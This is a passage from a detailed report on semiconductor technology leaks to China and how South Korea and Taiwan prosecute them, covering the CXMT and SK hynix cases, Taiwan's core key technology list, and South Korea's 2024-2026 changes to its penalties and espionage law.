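Kim and his accomplices went back to the Seoul High Court, but the outcome is unclear. The headline of 유's July 2026 article, *'수십조원 피해' 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% "처벌 강화해야"*, gives the sentence for the CXMT leak as six years and four months. That matches none of the earlier sentences and may be the result of Kim's retrial. But two months later, 채 still described his case as one the Supreme Court had sent back and didn't mention a new sentence.

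### When the technology was not on the list

The companion judgment involved seven people who had agreed with others to develop a grabber at two Chinese companies. The grabber was a component for equipment that tests camera modules meant for Apple. The seven used secrets from the company that made the original. In August and September 2022 they passed source code to each other on USB sticks, emailed a program, and posted circuit diagrams and a parts list in a group chat on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app.

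The Supreme Court sent the disclosure and acquisition charges back to the Seoul High Court, as it did in Kim's case. It did not revive the charges under the Industrial Technology Protection Act, which the lower courts had found unproven. It saw no error in how those courts had applied the term "advanced technology".

The term comes from a trade ministry notice of advanced technologies and products, which is separate from the core list. Technology covered by the notice can qualify as industrial technology under the act.

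The same notice decided part of a case against a former SK hynix employee. He worked at the company's Chinese subsidiary and was looking for a new job in 2022. According to Baek (2026), in *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets*, he had offers from companies including HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the Chinese telecoms group Huawei. He printed or photographed documents from SK hynix's internal system, against its security rules, and used them to write his résumé. The résumé, which he sent to a Chinese company, contained some of the secrets, which concerned image sensors.

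The trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for leaking trade secrets. It acquitted him over documents on hybrid bonding because the ministry's notice did not cover the technology in the documents. Hybrid bonding is a way of joining chips that manufacturers need for the stacked memory in AI processors. The Seoul High Court upheld both the acquittal and the sentence in a ruling reported in August 2026. It said a court must apply the notice as it stood at the time of the act, according to 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026).

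That is fair to defendants, who can't check a list before it is written. But a list protects new technology badly, because a method may become valuable before the ministry adds it. Here the failed charge probably made little difference to the sentence. The maximum for leaking a trade secret abroad was the same as for leaking industrial technology outside the core list. The judges criticised the theft severely but took the man's confession into account. Reuters' *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm* (2026) notes that the company had recovered most of what he took.

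In May 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court overturned a Samsung Engineering employee's acquittal under the Industrial Technology Protection Act and ordered a fresh review, according to Financial News' *Supreme Court Says Semiconductor 'Ultra-Pure Water Technology' Also Qualifies as a National* (2026). The employee had taken technology for ultra-pure water, which chip plants use to rinse wafers, to a Chinese consultancy.

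These disputes depend heavily on whether a particular document falls under a technology listed in an official notice. That is a question for technical experts, who may disagree. Trade secret cases also raise hard questions, but the owner can usually answer them with its own records of who had access and what they signed.

### Other cases, and one whose outcome is unclear

The most recent indictment concerns probe cards, which touch the circuits on a finished wafer to test them. In October 2026 prosecutors in Daejeon charged three people who had left a Korean probe-card maker for a Chinese company, and detained one of them. The three allegedly used their former employer's technical files to develop products in China. According to 윤 (2026), *반도체 검사 부품 첨단기술 중국서 무단 사용…3명 재판행*, the files covered technology that the government had designated as advanced.

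That investigation began with a tip from an intelligence agency. Specialist police from the intellectual property ministry investigated first, and prosecutors added charges under the Industrial Technology Protection Act only after investigating further. The prosecutors also asked the ministry for another technical analysis before filing the case, perhaps to avoid losing the argument about listing. No court has yet tested the allegations.

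In another case, in June 2026, the Daejeon High Court upheld prison sentences for former researchers who had leaked wafer-polishing technology to a Chinese company. According to the headline of 이데일리's *승진 탈락하자…반도체 기술·인력 중국에 넘긴 연구원, 2심도 실형* (2026), one of them acted after missing a promotion and handed over staff as well as technology. 서울신문 reported that the judges called the crime planned and organised, and gave his accomplices longer terms than the trial court had.

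The best-known accusation is against Choi Jin-seok, a former executive at Samsung and SK hynix. In June 2023, prosecutors in Suwon charged him with using stolen Samsung data, including a plant's floor plans, to try to build a copy of a Samsung chip factory in Xi'an, China. The project lost its funding and the copy was never built. Choi denied the charges. In 2024, police arrested him again, this time over Samsung's 20-nanometre DRAM technology and CHJS, a company he had set up in Chengdu.

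The Korea Times article *Korea to toughen penalties for technology theft* described an early stage of the second case without naming Choi. Police wanted to arrest a former Samsung researcher whom they accused of leaking data, including 700 blueprints, to CHJS. It is unclear whether either case against Choi has reached a verdict, so neither shows much about how courts treat the theft of a whole factory design.

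The longest prison term among these cases was ten years. According to the same article, an appeal court had recently imposed it on one of two brothers over cleaning equipment technology from Semes, a Samsung subsidiary. Prosecutors valued the damage to Semes at 210 billion won.

### How the secrets left, and who came for them

In nearly every case, somebody had moved or was trying to move to a Chinese company. CXMT recruited through personal contacts. The man who approached Jeon was an interpreter for CXMT's chief technology officer. 채 reports that CXMT offered Samsung engineers at least double their previous salary after tax. Some were employed on paper by a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up, or travelled to Hefei through other cities. CXMT's managers used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung.

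Jeon admitted in court that CXMT staff also had security instructions. They were to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. Anyone arrested or stopped from travelling was to send four heart symbols on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. These precautions suggest that some people at CXMT expected legal trouble, but they don't prove that every Korean engineer there knew about the stolen recipe.

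The SK hynix employee leaked secrets before he got the new job, using them to show a future employer what he knew. The judges warned that foreign competitors could collect technology this way "under the pretext of recruiting talent". A company can obtain secrets without asking for them if applicants include them in their résumés.

The methods of copying were mostly simple:

- Park allegedly wrote out the DRAM recipe by hand.
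- The SK hynix employee printed documents or photographed them.
- Kim's group uploaded drawings to a shared server.
- The camera-module group used USB sticks, email and a group chat.

A company can log downloads and block USB ports, but neither measure stops someone from copying what is on the screen into a notebook or photographing it with a phone. Digital sharing is easier to trace afterwards. In the camera-module case, prosecutors used messages and files to list who sent what to whom, often with exact dates. Kim's photographs exposed the CXMT leak after Park's handwritten notes had gone unnoticed.

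Chip technology can also leak through suppliers, which may have weaker security than their customers. Eugene Technology's drawings were valuable because chip makers build their processes around such machines. Son and colleagues write that in 2012, employees of test equipment suppliers were suspected of leaking Samsung and LG display technology to China.

Son and colleagues want courts to be able to ban the use of stolen technology before prosecutors file charges, and even to halt production. That would address the delay in the CXMT case, where the first sentence came more than eight years after the leak. But a chipmaker in Hefei could ignore such an order, as it could a civil judgment, unless it had assets or customers in a country willing to enforce it.

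### Can engineers carry a recipe in their heads?

Most of the remaining CXMT defendants say they did not know anyone had stolen Samsung's recipe. Their lawyers argue that experienced engineers pooled what they remembered and developed the process together. If that is true, the case against them is much weaker, because engineers are free to use the general skills they have built up over a career and can hardly avoid using them when they change jobs.

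At his first trial, Jeon said that former Samsung engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, but on appeal he said they could not. His second answer fits better with a document of more than 600 steps, each with its own equipment and settings, but it also helped him present himself as a cooperative witness.

In May 2024, the Supreme Court ruled on how judges can establish an improper purpose, in a case about waterproof adhesives for phones. An employee had photocopied the manufacturing instructions and given them to two competitors in turn. As Hyoun-Ja Park and Minji Ryan Kim explain in *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea*, an appeal court acquitted all the defendants. It feared that finding an improper purpose too easily would restrict people's freedom to change jobs, and it thought that skills and experience gained at work should belong to the employee. The Supreme Court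 disagreed and held that judges can infer the purpose from circumstances such as the defendants' profession and motives. Park and Kim consider the ruling a strong deterrent.

But the adhesive makers had photocopies, so the ruling doesn't settle how to treat engineers who bring only what they remember. In the CXMT trial, prosecutors can cite Park's 12 pages and Kim's photographs as proof that a copy existed. They still have to persuade the court that Yang and his colleagues knew where their recipe came from.

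## Taiwan's 2022 law against economic espionage

In May 2022 Taiwan's legislature made it a crime to take core key technology secrets on behalf of a foreign party, and a separate crime to take them for use abroad, with sentences of up to 12 years in prison. Prosecutors could not bring charges under these provisions until December 2023, when the government published its first list of core key technologies. Until then, they had to rely on the Trade Secrets Act.

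### The Trade Secrets Act and the Micron case

Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act took effect in 1996 without criminal penalties. Officials said at the time that other laws already punished the theft of secrets. 章忠信 (2023), a law professor at Soochow University in Taipei, gives different reasons in *保護？還是管制？*. The government feared that criminal penalties would hurt local industry too much, 章 writes, and it didn't want a debate over penalties to delay a law it had promised under threat of American trade retaliation. The legislature added prison terms in 2013, according to the amendment history of the Trade Secrets Act (*營業秘密法*).

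The best-known case under those penalties involved Micron, an American memory chipmaker with factories in Taiwan. In 2016 United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company in China. UMC hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese operations, and some brought Micron's files with them. US prosecutors later alleged that one engineer had taken more than 900 files.

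Taiwanese prosecutors charged UMC and three of its employees in 2017. In June 2020 the Taichung District Court sentenced the employees to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison and fined UMC NT$100 million. UMC settled with Micron in November 2021. Two months later, an appeal court cut the company's fine to NT$20 million, and the employees avoided prison.

In the United States, UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid $60 million, more than 80 times the final Taiwanese fine. Fujian Jinhua, which stood to benefit from the files, denied wrongdoing, and an American judge acquitted it in February 2024. The engineers who brought the files over served no prison time.

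Taiwan's legislators passed the new law four months after the UMC appeal ruling. One of them, Chiang Yung-chang of the governing Democratic Progressive Party, complained that prosecutors sometimes deferred charges or accepted plea bargains in economic espionage cases because large companies were hard to deal with, the Taipei Times reported. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau estimated that the secrets in 26 cases it uncovered in 2021 may have been worth more than NT$211.8 billion, though the value of a secret is hard to estimate.

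DIGITIMES traces the amendments to another incident, in which key technology and staff from the Taiwanese company Hestia Power moved to Shanghai Hestia Power. This is an odd case to cite for a law against theft, because the new crimes would not apply if the owner of a secret approved its transfer to China.

A year before the vote, the Taipei Times (2021) warned that if Taiwan treated business secrets as a security matter, it would be difficult to define which technologies deserved protection. It added that the government would have to watch every country that might threaten Taiwan's industrial lead, not only China. The legislature accepted that consequence, and the crimes it created cover work for any foreign country, including friendly ones.

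### Two crimes built on the same four acts

Article 3 of Taiwan's National Security Act prohibits four kinds of conduct with core key technology secrets:

- obtaining them by theft, fraud, threats, unauthorised copying or other improper means, or using or disclosing them afterwards
- copying, using or disclosing secrets that a person already knows or holds, without authorisation or beyond its limits
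- keeping or hiding secrets after the owner has told the holder to delete or destroy them
- obtaining, using or disclosing secrets while knowing that somebody else mishandled them in one of these ways

The list covers insiders as well as outsiders. An engineer who is allowed to open a process file commits one of these acts if she copies it for a purpose her employer has not authorised. Someone who receives the file from her is also covered, but only if he knows how she got it. South Korea, by contrast, punishes some people who did not know that a technology was stolen but should have realised it.

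These acts are crimes under Article 3 only if they have a link to another country. The economic espionage offence requires the person to act for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force. It also covers acting for an organisation that one of these has set up or substantially controls, or for a person one of them has sent. The extraterritorial use offence requires only that the person intend to use the secret outside Taiwan.

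| | Economic espionage offence | Extraterritorial use offence |
|---|---|---|
| What the prosecutor must show, besides a prohibited act | The person acted for a foreign party | The person intended the secret for use abroad |
| Prison | 5 to 12 years | 3 to 10 years |
| Possible additional fine | NT$5 million to NT$100 million | NT$5 million to NT$50 million |

The extraterritorial use offence is complete once somebody commits one of the four acts with the required intention, even if the secrets never reach a foreign factory. The Taipei Times therefore described it too narrowly as illegal use of the secrets in other countries.

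Suppose an engineer copies the settings for an advanced chip process. If a Chinese state-owned chip maker asked her to do it, she has probably committed economic espionage. If nobody asked her and she plans to use the settings to start her own company in Singapore, the extraterritorial use offence fits better. If she takes them to a competitor in Hsinchu, Taiwan's main chip-making city, for use there, neither offence applies unless that competitor is working for a foreign party. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to use the Trade Secrets Act, however valuable the process is.

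The law is harder to apply when the buyer is a privately owned company abroad. Article 3 covers organisations that a foreign country or mainland China substantially controls, but doesn't explain how much control is enough. A prosecutor who can't prove that a government controls the buyer can still try to prove that the engineer meant the files to leave Taiwan.

Liu Yi-chun, the prosecutor who objected to Taiwan's double test of trade secret and listed technology, traces both offences to American and South Korean law in *營業秘密之保護與經濟間諜之研究* (2022). The economic espionage offence focuses on a foreign power's involvement, which Liu expects prosecutors to struggle to prove. She warns that the extraterritorial use offence, which focuses on information leaving Taiwan, is poorly suited to cases where a foreign power works through an agent inside Taiwan.

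Her warning about agents matters because Chinese companies have often recruited in Taiwan through local firms or hidden offices. In March 2022 investigators raided eight Chinese-funded companies and research centres and questioned nearly 60 people. If an engineer takes secrets to such an office and uses them there, the secrets may never leave Taiwan. The prosecutor then has to show who controls the office, which its owners have tried to hide.

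### Fines, confessions and the employer's share

According to the official text in Taiwan's national law database (全國法規資料庫), courts must sentence convicted offenders to prison and may also fine them, though several news reports give the penalty as prison or a fine. If the offender gained more than the maximum fine, the court can raise the fine to between two and ten times the gain. Public employees, teachers and military personnel sentenced to prison also lose their pensions, even if they have already retired.

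The law also covers attempts, so an engineer whom guards stop at the gate with a drive full of files can be punished even if the files never reached anyone. But Article 8, which sets the penalties, doesn't cover someone who has only made plans. South Korea does punish planning, and Liu recommended that criminal liability in Taiwan start earlier too.

The act offers a good deal of leniency to people who cooperate:

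- **Turning oneself in:** the court may reduce the sentence or waive it. It must waive it if this leads to other offenders or prevents serious harm to national security or interests.
- **Confessing:** the court may reduce the sentence if the person confesses during the investigation and at every trial stage. If the confession exposes others or prevents serious harm, the court must reduce or waive the sentence.

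The reduction requires a confession at every stage, so Jeon, the former Samsung employee who confessed only on appeal in the CXMT case, would not have qualified for it in Taiwan. The rule gives suspects a reason to talk early, while investigators can still find the files and the buyer. It also puts pressure on people with a real defence to confess, because they lose the reduction if they contest the charge at trial.

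The difference between the two minimum sentences matters most for people who confess. Taiwan's Criminal Code lets courts suspend prison terms of up to two years, and an ordinary reduction can cut a sentence by up to half. The three-year minimum for extraterritorial use can therefore fall to 18 months, which makes a suspended sentence possible. The five-year minimum for economic espionage can fall only to two and a half years, so the offender goes to prison unless the court finds another ground for leniency.

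If a company's representative, agent or employee commits either offence in the course of their work, the court must also fine the company, within the same limits as for the individual. The company avoids the fine only if its representative did everything possible to prevent the offence.

This rule is aimed mainly at the company that receives the secret, as in the UMC case. If a chip maker's engineer secretly copies its files for a competitor, the chip maker is the victim, and the copying is not part of the engineer's job. But if the competitor hires him and he uses the files in its laboratory, the competitor may have to show how it tried to stop him. A clause in his contract against bringing files from his old employer would help, but a court could reasonably ask whether anyone checked that he complied.

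A fine of NT$100 million (about $3.2 million in late 2023) is small for a large chip maker. The fine can rise with the offender's gains, though it is unclear from the text whether these include the company's gains or only the individual's. A conviction may also hurt the company's business, because customers have to trust chip suppliers with their designs.

### How a technology gets onto Taiwan's list

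A core key technology must pass a test in two parts. Its outflow would have to seriously harm national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. It must also meet at least one of two conditions:

1. Taiwan needs to control it because of international agreements, defence needs or the security of critical infrastructure.
2. It can help Taiwan produce leading technology or greatly improve the competitiveness of an important industry.

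The competitiveness condition is broad enough to cover technologies with no obvious link to security, because a government could argue that almost any profitable export industry is important.

The National Science and Technology Council runs the selection under *國家核心關鍵技術認定辦法*, the designation rules it issued in April 2023. A special office within the council follows developments in Taiwan and abroad and drafts proposals, which a review committee of 21 to 27 members then considers. The council picks the members from industry, universities, research agencies, and the defence, intelligence and justice authorities, and its minister chairs the meetings.

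As in South Korea, one ministry both proposes technologies and leads the debate about them. Taiwan has an extra step after the committee, in which the cabinet makes the final announcement. The cabinet sends the list to the legislature only for its records, so legislators can't veto an entry.

Article 3 also requires regular reviews of listed technologies but sets no schedule for them. Reviews could remove technologies that have become common knowledge, but so far the list has only grown.

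### Why the law waited until December 2023

Article 3 protects only technologies that the cabinet has announced, so the two offences could not apply until there was a list. The council had to write rules for choosing technologies before it could draw up that list. When 章 wrote about the law in April 2023, those rules did not yet exist and the cabinet had not set a starting date for the amendments. The Taiwan Statebuilding Party, a small party that favours independence, held a press conference in August to complain about weak punishment of Chinese espionage.

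Press reports conflict on when the law took effect. *Law to combat espionage takes effect* (Chung and Liu, 2022) gives the date as November 2022, but the rules it describes come from amendments to a separate law on relations with mainland China, which the legislature passed on the same day. Those amendments restrict disguised Chinese investment and require some people who work on core technologies to get permission before traveling to China. Taiwan's National Security Act lets the cabinet decide when the Act takes effect, and 章's article shows that the cabinet had not set a date five months after Chung and Liu's report.

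The cabinet then brought the act into force in stages. Wu and Chung (2023), in *Stiffer penalties under National Security Act take effect*, reported that the rules against supplying the military with Chinese goods took effect on 1 December 2023. The economic espionage provisions followed ten days later, according to a Taipei Times editorial.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2022 | The legislature passes the amendments |
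| 8 June 2022 | The government promulgates them, without a starting date |
| 26 April 2023 | The council issues the designation rules |
| 5 December 2023 | The cabinet announces the first 22 technologies |
| 11 December 2023 | The two offences take effect |
| 31 December 2024 | The list grows to 32 technologies |
| By the end of November 2025 | The list reaches 42 |
| 11 November 2026 | The council publishes a draft with 46 |

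Because of the delay, nobody could commit either crime until almost 19 months after the vote. Criminal law generally does not apply new offences or heavier penalties to earlier acts, so thefts during those months fall under the Trade Secrets Act, with its one-year minimum sentence for use abroad. The same problem recurs each time the list grows, since someone who stole a technology before it was listed is not guilty of either offence.

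### What the list covers

Lee and Li's *Executive Yuan Publishes Amendment to the List of National Core Key Technologies* lists the 32 entries in force from the end of 2024 and the ministry responsible for each. The table groups the entries by ministry.

| Responsible body | On the list since December 2023 | Added in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of National Defense | Carbon-fibre and heat-resistant materials, friend-or-foe identification, target seekers, phased-array detection, ramjet engines | None |
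| National Science and Technology Council | Satellite control and seven kinds of space equipment or image processing | Propulsion and flight control for launching small satellites, quantum bits, low-temperature chip circuits |
| Ministry of Economic Affairs | Chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, advanced chip packaging | Gallium nitride chip design and manufacturing, silicon carbide power chips, AI chip design, links between small chips, battery cells |
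| Ministry of Digital Affairs | Chip security, encryption designed to resist quantum computers, active network defence | None |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Breeding and cultivation methods, agricultural biochips, expert systems for greenhouses and fish farms | None |

Chuang and Chan's *Taiwan expands list of core national technologies to strengthen trade secret protection* reports that Taiwan added ten technologies to the list, bringing the total to 42. About a quarter relate to semiconductors, according to Managing IP's *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*. Chips were the main reason for the law, but the list covers much more than the chip industry. Leaking a fish-breeding method to a foreign government carries the same five-year minimum sentence as leaking how to make TSMC's latest processor.

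The draft of November 2026 would add four technologies and change six. 師瑞德 of the news site SETN (2026) reports that the draft covers semiconductors, AI, space, defence, drones and biotechnology. The council has invited public comments and expects to publish the final list by the end of the year. Until then, the current list of 42 technologies applies.

The 2024 entry on AI covers the design of high-performance chips for AI computing, so it would protect a processor's circuit plans but not the weights of a model that runs on the processor. Lee and Li describe the entry more broadly, as covering "AI high-performance computing technology".

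None of the 32 entries names memory chips either. The general entry for chip manufacturing could cover a DRAM process at 14 nanometres or below, but would not cover an older one. If engineers took an older process today, as in the UMC case, prosecutors might well have to use the Trade Secrets Act again.

### A specialist court and secret evidence

Cases involving either offence start in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, which puts judges who know trade secret disputes in charge of the evidence from the beginning. Appeals go to the Supreme Court, which reviews points of law, so both sides have only one full chance to argue the facts. The UMC prosecution reached the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court only on appeal, after three years in the district court.

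The court may set up a dedicated panel or assign the cases to particular judges. Chiu Hsien-chih, a legislator from the New Power Party, objected during the debate that this might break the principle that nobody should choose the judge for a case. The risk would be smaller if the court had several specialist judges and assigned cases to them at random, but then each judge would gain less experience.

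A prosecution can also put the stolen secret at risk again. To prove that files contained a trade secret, a company must show investigators their contents, and the defence needs to see enough to answer the charge. 李志強 explains in *經濟安全＝國家安全* that companies were reluctant to report thefts because they feared a further leak. The legislature responded in December 2019 by introducing the investigation confidentiality order.

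A prosecutor can issue such an order without a request from the company. Anyone under the order may use what they learn only for the investigation, and may not share it with anyone the order doesn't cover. The owner of the secret gets a chance to comment. Once the case reaches court, the judge can issue a similar order for the trial.

These rules also apply to core key technology cases, with harsher penalties. Breaking an investigation order carries up to three years in prison in an ordinary trade secret case and up to five in a core key technology case. The penalty also applies to someone who breaks the order abroad, even if doing so is legal there. Taiwan would still have trouble punishing someone who stayed abroad.

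The orders deal fairly well with copied files, but a lawyer or expert who studies a chip process for the defence will remember some of it and may later work for another chip company.

### Where Taiwan's law stops short of South Korea's

South Korean law requires a company that owns a listed technology to guard it, report leaks, and report exports or get approval for them. Taiwan's Article 3 imposes no such duties. A Taiwanese company that neglects security may lose its trade secret protection, but it commits no offence.

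In the earlier example, a chip maker wants its own factory in China to use a new process. In South Korea, managers who skip a required approval can go to prison. Under Article 3 of Taiwan's law, the company can authorise its own engineers to share the process, so they are not misusing a secret. The company may still need permission under other laws, such as those on investment in China.

One paragraph of Article 3 only sets out which technologies the government may list as core key technologies. It gives a need for controls as one reason for listing a technology, but doesn't create an export licence, name an authority to grant one or set a penalty for exporting without one. Atsumi & Sakai's *台灣國家安全法與國家核心關鍵技術* (2025), a newsletter from a Japanese law firm, nevertheless cites this paragraph to suggest that Article 3 authorises export controls on these technologies.

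Taiwan does have controls in other laws. In *營業秘密保護之研究*, the Taipei prosecutor 楊石宇 (2024) treats trade secret protection as one part of the country's defences against technology leaks. Spreading the rules over several laws makes it harder for companies to know what they must do, but it also means that a listing under Taiwan's National Security Act places very little burden on the owner. A Korean company has good reason to fight a listing that would subject its exports to review, whereas a listing in Taiwan mostly brings heavier penalties for anyone who steals from the company. This may be one reason Taiwan's list could almost double in two years.

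## South Korea raises penalties and widens its espionage law, 2024 to 2026

South Korea already had stricter rules than Taiwan, and it tightened them three times between 2024 and 2026. In July 2024, new sentencing guidelines raised the prison terms that judges normally consider for leaking technology abroad. In July 2025, amendments to the Industrial Technology Protection Act made such leaks easier to prove and more than quadrupled the maximum fine. In September 2026, the Criminal Act's ban on espionage, which in practice had covered only spying for North Korea, expanded to cover spying for any foreign country.

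### Longer sentences and less credit for a clean record

Before July 2024, South Korea's sentencing guidelines recommended far shorter prison terms than the statutes allowed. The maximum for leaking a trade secret abroad was 15 years, but the guidelines recommended one to three and a half years for an ordinary case. Judges can suspend sentences of up to three years, which covered most of that range. The guidelines also had no separate range for national core technologies, even though the law set a three-year minimum for leaking them abroad.

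The Supreme Court's Sentencing Commission announced new ranges for its sentencing guidelines in March 2024, and Park and Kim list them alongside the old ones. The guidelines don't bind judges, but a judge who departs from them has to explain why in the judgment.

| What the offender leaked abroad | Mitigated range | Standard range | Aggravated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret, before July 2024 | 10 to 18 months | 1 to 3.5 years | 2 to 6 years |
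| Trade secret, since July 2024 | 10 months to 3 years | 1.5 to 5 years | 3 to 8 years |
| Industrial technology outside the core list, since July 2024 | 1 to 3.5 years | 2 to 6 years | 4 to 10 years |
| National core technology, since July 2024 | 2 to 5 years | 3 to 7 years | 5 to 12 years |

Judges can raise a recommended term by up to half, to a maximum of 18 years for core technologies and 15 years for other industrial technology.

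The standard range for core technologies starts at three years, so in an ordinary case only the lowest sentence keeps the offender out of prison. The mitigated range leaves more room to avoid prison because it starts a year below the statutory minimum, which Korean judges can go under when they find extenuating circumstances. An offender has a better chance of a mitigated sentence if investigators recovered the files before anyone used them, or if the victim has forgiven the offender or received substantial compensation. Careful planning by a group, severe damage to the victim and a special duty of confidentiality count against the offender.

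The guidelines also stopped treating a clean criminal record as a substantial reason to suspend a sentence. This matters a great deal in technology cases because almost every defendant could cite one. Someone who has spent twenty years at a chip company and has access to its best processes is unlikely to have a criminal record, and a clean record may even have helped them get that access. Judges can still take a clean record into account, but Park and Kim expect more first offenders to go to prison.

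In the CXMT case, the trial court sentenced Kim and Jeon to seven years each, which matches the top of the new standard range for core technologies, and the appeal court shortened both terms. Given how much prosecutors say Samsung lost, these sentences suggest that judges will be slow to use the upper end of the aggravated range.

### Higher fines and damages

The National Assembly amended the Industrial Technology Protection Act on 27 December 2024, and the changes took effect on 22 July 2025. The maximum fine for leaking a core technology abroad rose from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (about $4.4 million). For other industrial technology it doubled to 3 billion won, according to an article by Korean lawyers on the legal directory Chambers. Civil courts can now award up to five times the proven loss for wilful misappropriation of industrial technology, up from three times.

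The old maximum fine was low compared with what prosecutors say some CXMT defendants earned in China, though courts also confiscate such gains. But the appeal court fined Kim far less than that maximum, and raising it makes no difference when judges stay so far below it.

### From purpose to knowledge

The amendments also changed what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's state of mind. A hypothetical engineer, Ms Han, works on flash memory with more than 200 layers, which is a national core technology. In 2024 a consultancy in Seoul offers her a well-paid job if she brings the process settings with her. She knows its only client is a chip maker in China. She copies the files and hands them over because she wants the salary, and she doesn't care where they end up.

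To get the three-year minimum in 2024, prosecutors had to prove that Han's purpose was to have the technology used abroad. Her lawyer could argue that her purpose was to get a job, and that what happened to the files was up to the consultancy. If the judges agreed, Han would have faced no minimum sentence and might only have been fined.

If Han did the same thing in August 2025, the argument would no longer help her. Prosecutors would only have to prove that she knew the technology would be used abroad, for example with a message from the consultancy naming its client. She would face at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won.

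The basic offence has become easier to prove as well:

| What prosecutors must prove about Han's state of mind | Until April 2023 | April 2023 to July 2025 | Since 22 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To convict her of breaching confidentiality | She aimed to make an unjust profit or harm her employer | She knew that harm would follow | Neither; she only has to have disclosed the technology deliberately |
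| To apply the heavier penalty for leaks abroad | Her purpose was use abroad | Her purpose was use abroad | She knew it would be used abroad |

Suppose the consultancy never told Han who its clients were, and she only suspected that some were Chinese. Chambers describes the new test as knowledge that the technology "will be used" overseas, which Han didn't have. But according to Asia Business Daily's *Fines Up to 6.5 Billion Won for Overseas Leakage*, the trade ministry considers it enough to be aware that the technology might be used overseas. Korean courts generally treat foreseeing and accepting a result as intending it, so the ministry may well be right. In that case the three-year minimum could apply to almost anyone who sells chip files to a firm with foreign customers, which seems harsh for a defendant who had only a suspicion.

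### Brokers, home copies and unreported exports

Introducing, brokering or soliciting a leak is now a separate offence. Previously, a recruiter who introduced an engineer to a foreign buyer but never touched the files committed none of the acts listed in the statute, so prosecutors could only try to charge him as an accomplice. The broker doesn't need to know that the leak will harm the owner, according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). Police began a 100-day crackdown on overseas leaks and their brokers two days after the amendments took effect.

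Offering an engineer double her salary is still legal. It becomes risky when the recruiter asks her to bring material from her employer, and that request can be indirect. A recruiter who asks for "examples of your recent work" could be soliciting a leak or just checking a résumé.

The amendments also cover people with contractual access who take technology out of its designated place without permission, or who use or disclose it beyond the permitted scope. This helps prosecutors when they find files at an engineer's home before she has accepted a new job. The provision could also apply to somebody who took a file home to finish a report, so its effect depends heavily on which cases prosecutors bring.

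Companies need only file a report before exporting core technology developed without government money. The main change for them is that exporting without that report, or with a false one, is now a crime even if they do not defy an order from the minister.

The minister can also act faster. If a company exports a core technology or goes through with a foreign takeover without permission, the minister can now immediately order it to stop. Previously, the minister first had to ask an intelligence agency to investigate and then take the findings to the committee. That procedure now applies only to companies that used deception to obtain approval or file a report. Anyone who ignores an order concerning a takeover faces a charge of up to 10 million won a day, or 3.65 billion won (about $2.5 million) a year, which a large foreign buyer could easily afford.

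### Companies that would rather not ask

Applying for a ruling on whether a technology was a core technology used to be voluntary, so a company could avoid finding out, keep exporting and hope the ministry wouldn't check. The ministry can now order a company, university or research institute to apply if it seems likely to hold a core technology. The organization then has 30 days to apply and can get up to 30 more with a good reason.

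Holders must also register with the ministry within 30 days of a ruling that they own a core or strategic technology, or of acquiring a core technology from another holder. With the register, the ministry should know which companies to watch when a foreign buyer appears or staff start leaving for a competitor.

The penalty for ignoring either duty is at most 10 million won, or about $6,800. Like the small fine for failing to report a leak, this will not deter a chip maker. But a company that refuses to apply now risks prosecution if it exports the technology, because the technology is on the list whether or not the company has asked about it.

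In return, the ministry planned to exempt exports from review, or simplify the review, when they arise from ordinary business and carry little risk of a leak. It also planned to help pay for security facilities. For a company that sends technical files to its own factory in China every week, a quicker review could be worth more than the subsidy.

### An espionage law for one enemy

The Criminal Act has punished espionage since 1953, but Article 98 covered only spying for an "enemy state", which in practice meant North Korea. The penalty was death, life imprisonment or a prison term of at least seven years, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIS Pushes for Enactment of 'Korean-Style Foreign Agent Registration Act'*. Prosecutors could not bring this charge against someone who spied for China unless they found a link to North Korea.

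Supporters of reform often cited military cases. In one, a civilian employee of the Defense Intelligence Command allegedly leaked a list of undercover agents to a Chinese national. Prosecutors used the Military Secret Protection Act rather than the espionage law, according to Lee (2026), in *Ruling party proposes expanding spy law beyond 'enemy state'*. In 2019, a former team leader at another military intelligence body was sentenced to four years in prison for leaking the names of officers active in China and elsewhere. That charge was not espionage either, according to Asia Business Daily's *Espionage Law Cannot Be Applied in Practice to Leaks of Defense Technology*.

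The case for reform was weaker for chips, because prosecutors could already use the Industrial Technology Protection Act. Forney argued in 2024 that South Korea still needed a law against economic espionage like the American one, which punishes theft of trade secrets for the benefit of entities linked to foreign governments. He compared the existing approach to arresting low-level criminals while ignoring the masterminds. The comparison is fair, but if the masterminds are officials in Beijing or executives in Hefei, a new offence alone won't make a Korean court any more likely to gain custody of them.

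The bill took more than a year to pass, although both main parties had supported the idea. In November 2024 a parliamentary subcommittee approved a version covering all foreign countries (The Korea Times, 2024), but the bill then stalled. Han Dong-hoon, who led the conservative People Power Party, accused the Democratic Party of quietly opposing the bill after promising to lead it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Handonghun*. After the Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, the intelligence service and the justice ministry asked for the change. Democratic Party lawmakers brought the final bill to the Assembly on 25 February 2026. The People Power Party filibustered because it opposed the wider set of Criminal Act revisions. The Assembly passed the bill the next day, and it took effect on 13 September.

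### What prosecutors must prove under Article 98-2

The new offence has its own article, 98-2. Moon (2026), in *Beyond North Korea, Seoul's spy law targets tech theft*, describes three things that a prosecutor must establish:

1. **A foreign link.** The accused acted under the direction, inducement or other communication of a foreign country or an equivalent organisation.
2. **An act.** The accused searched for, collected, disclosed, transferred or brokered information.
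3. **A state secret.** The information was one.

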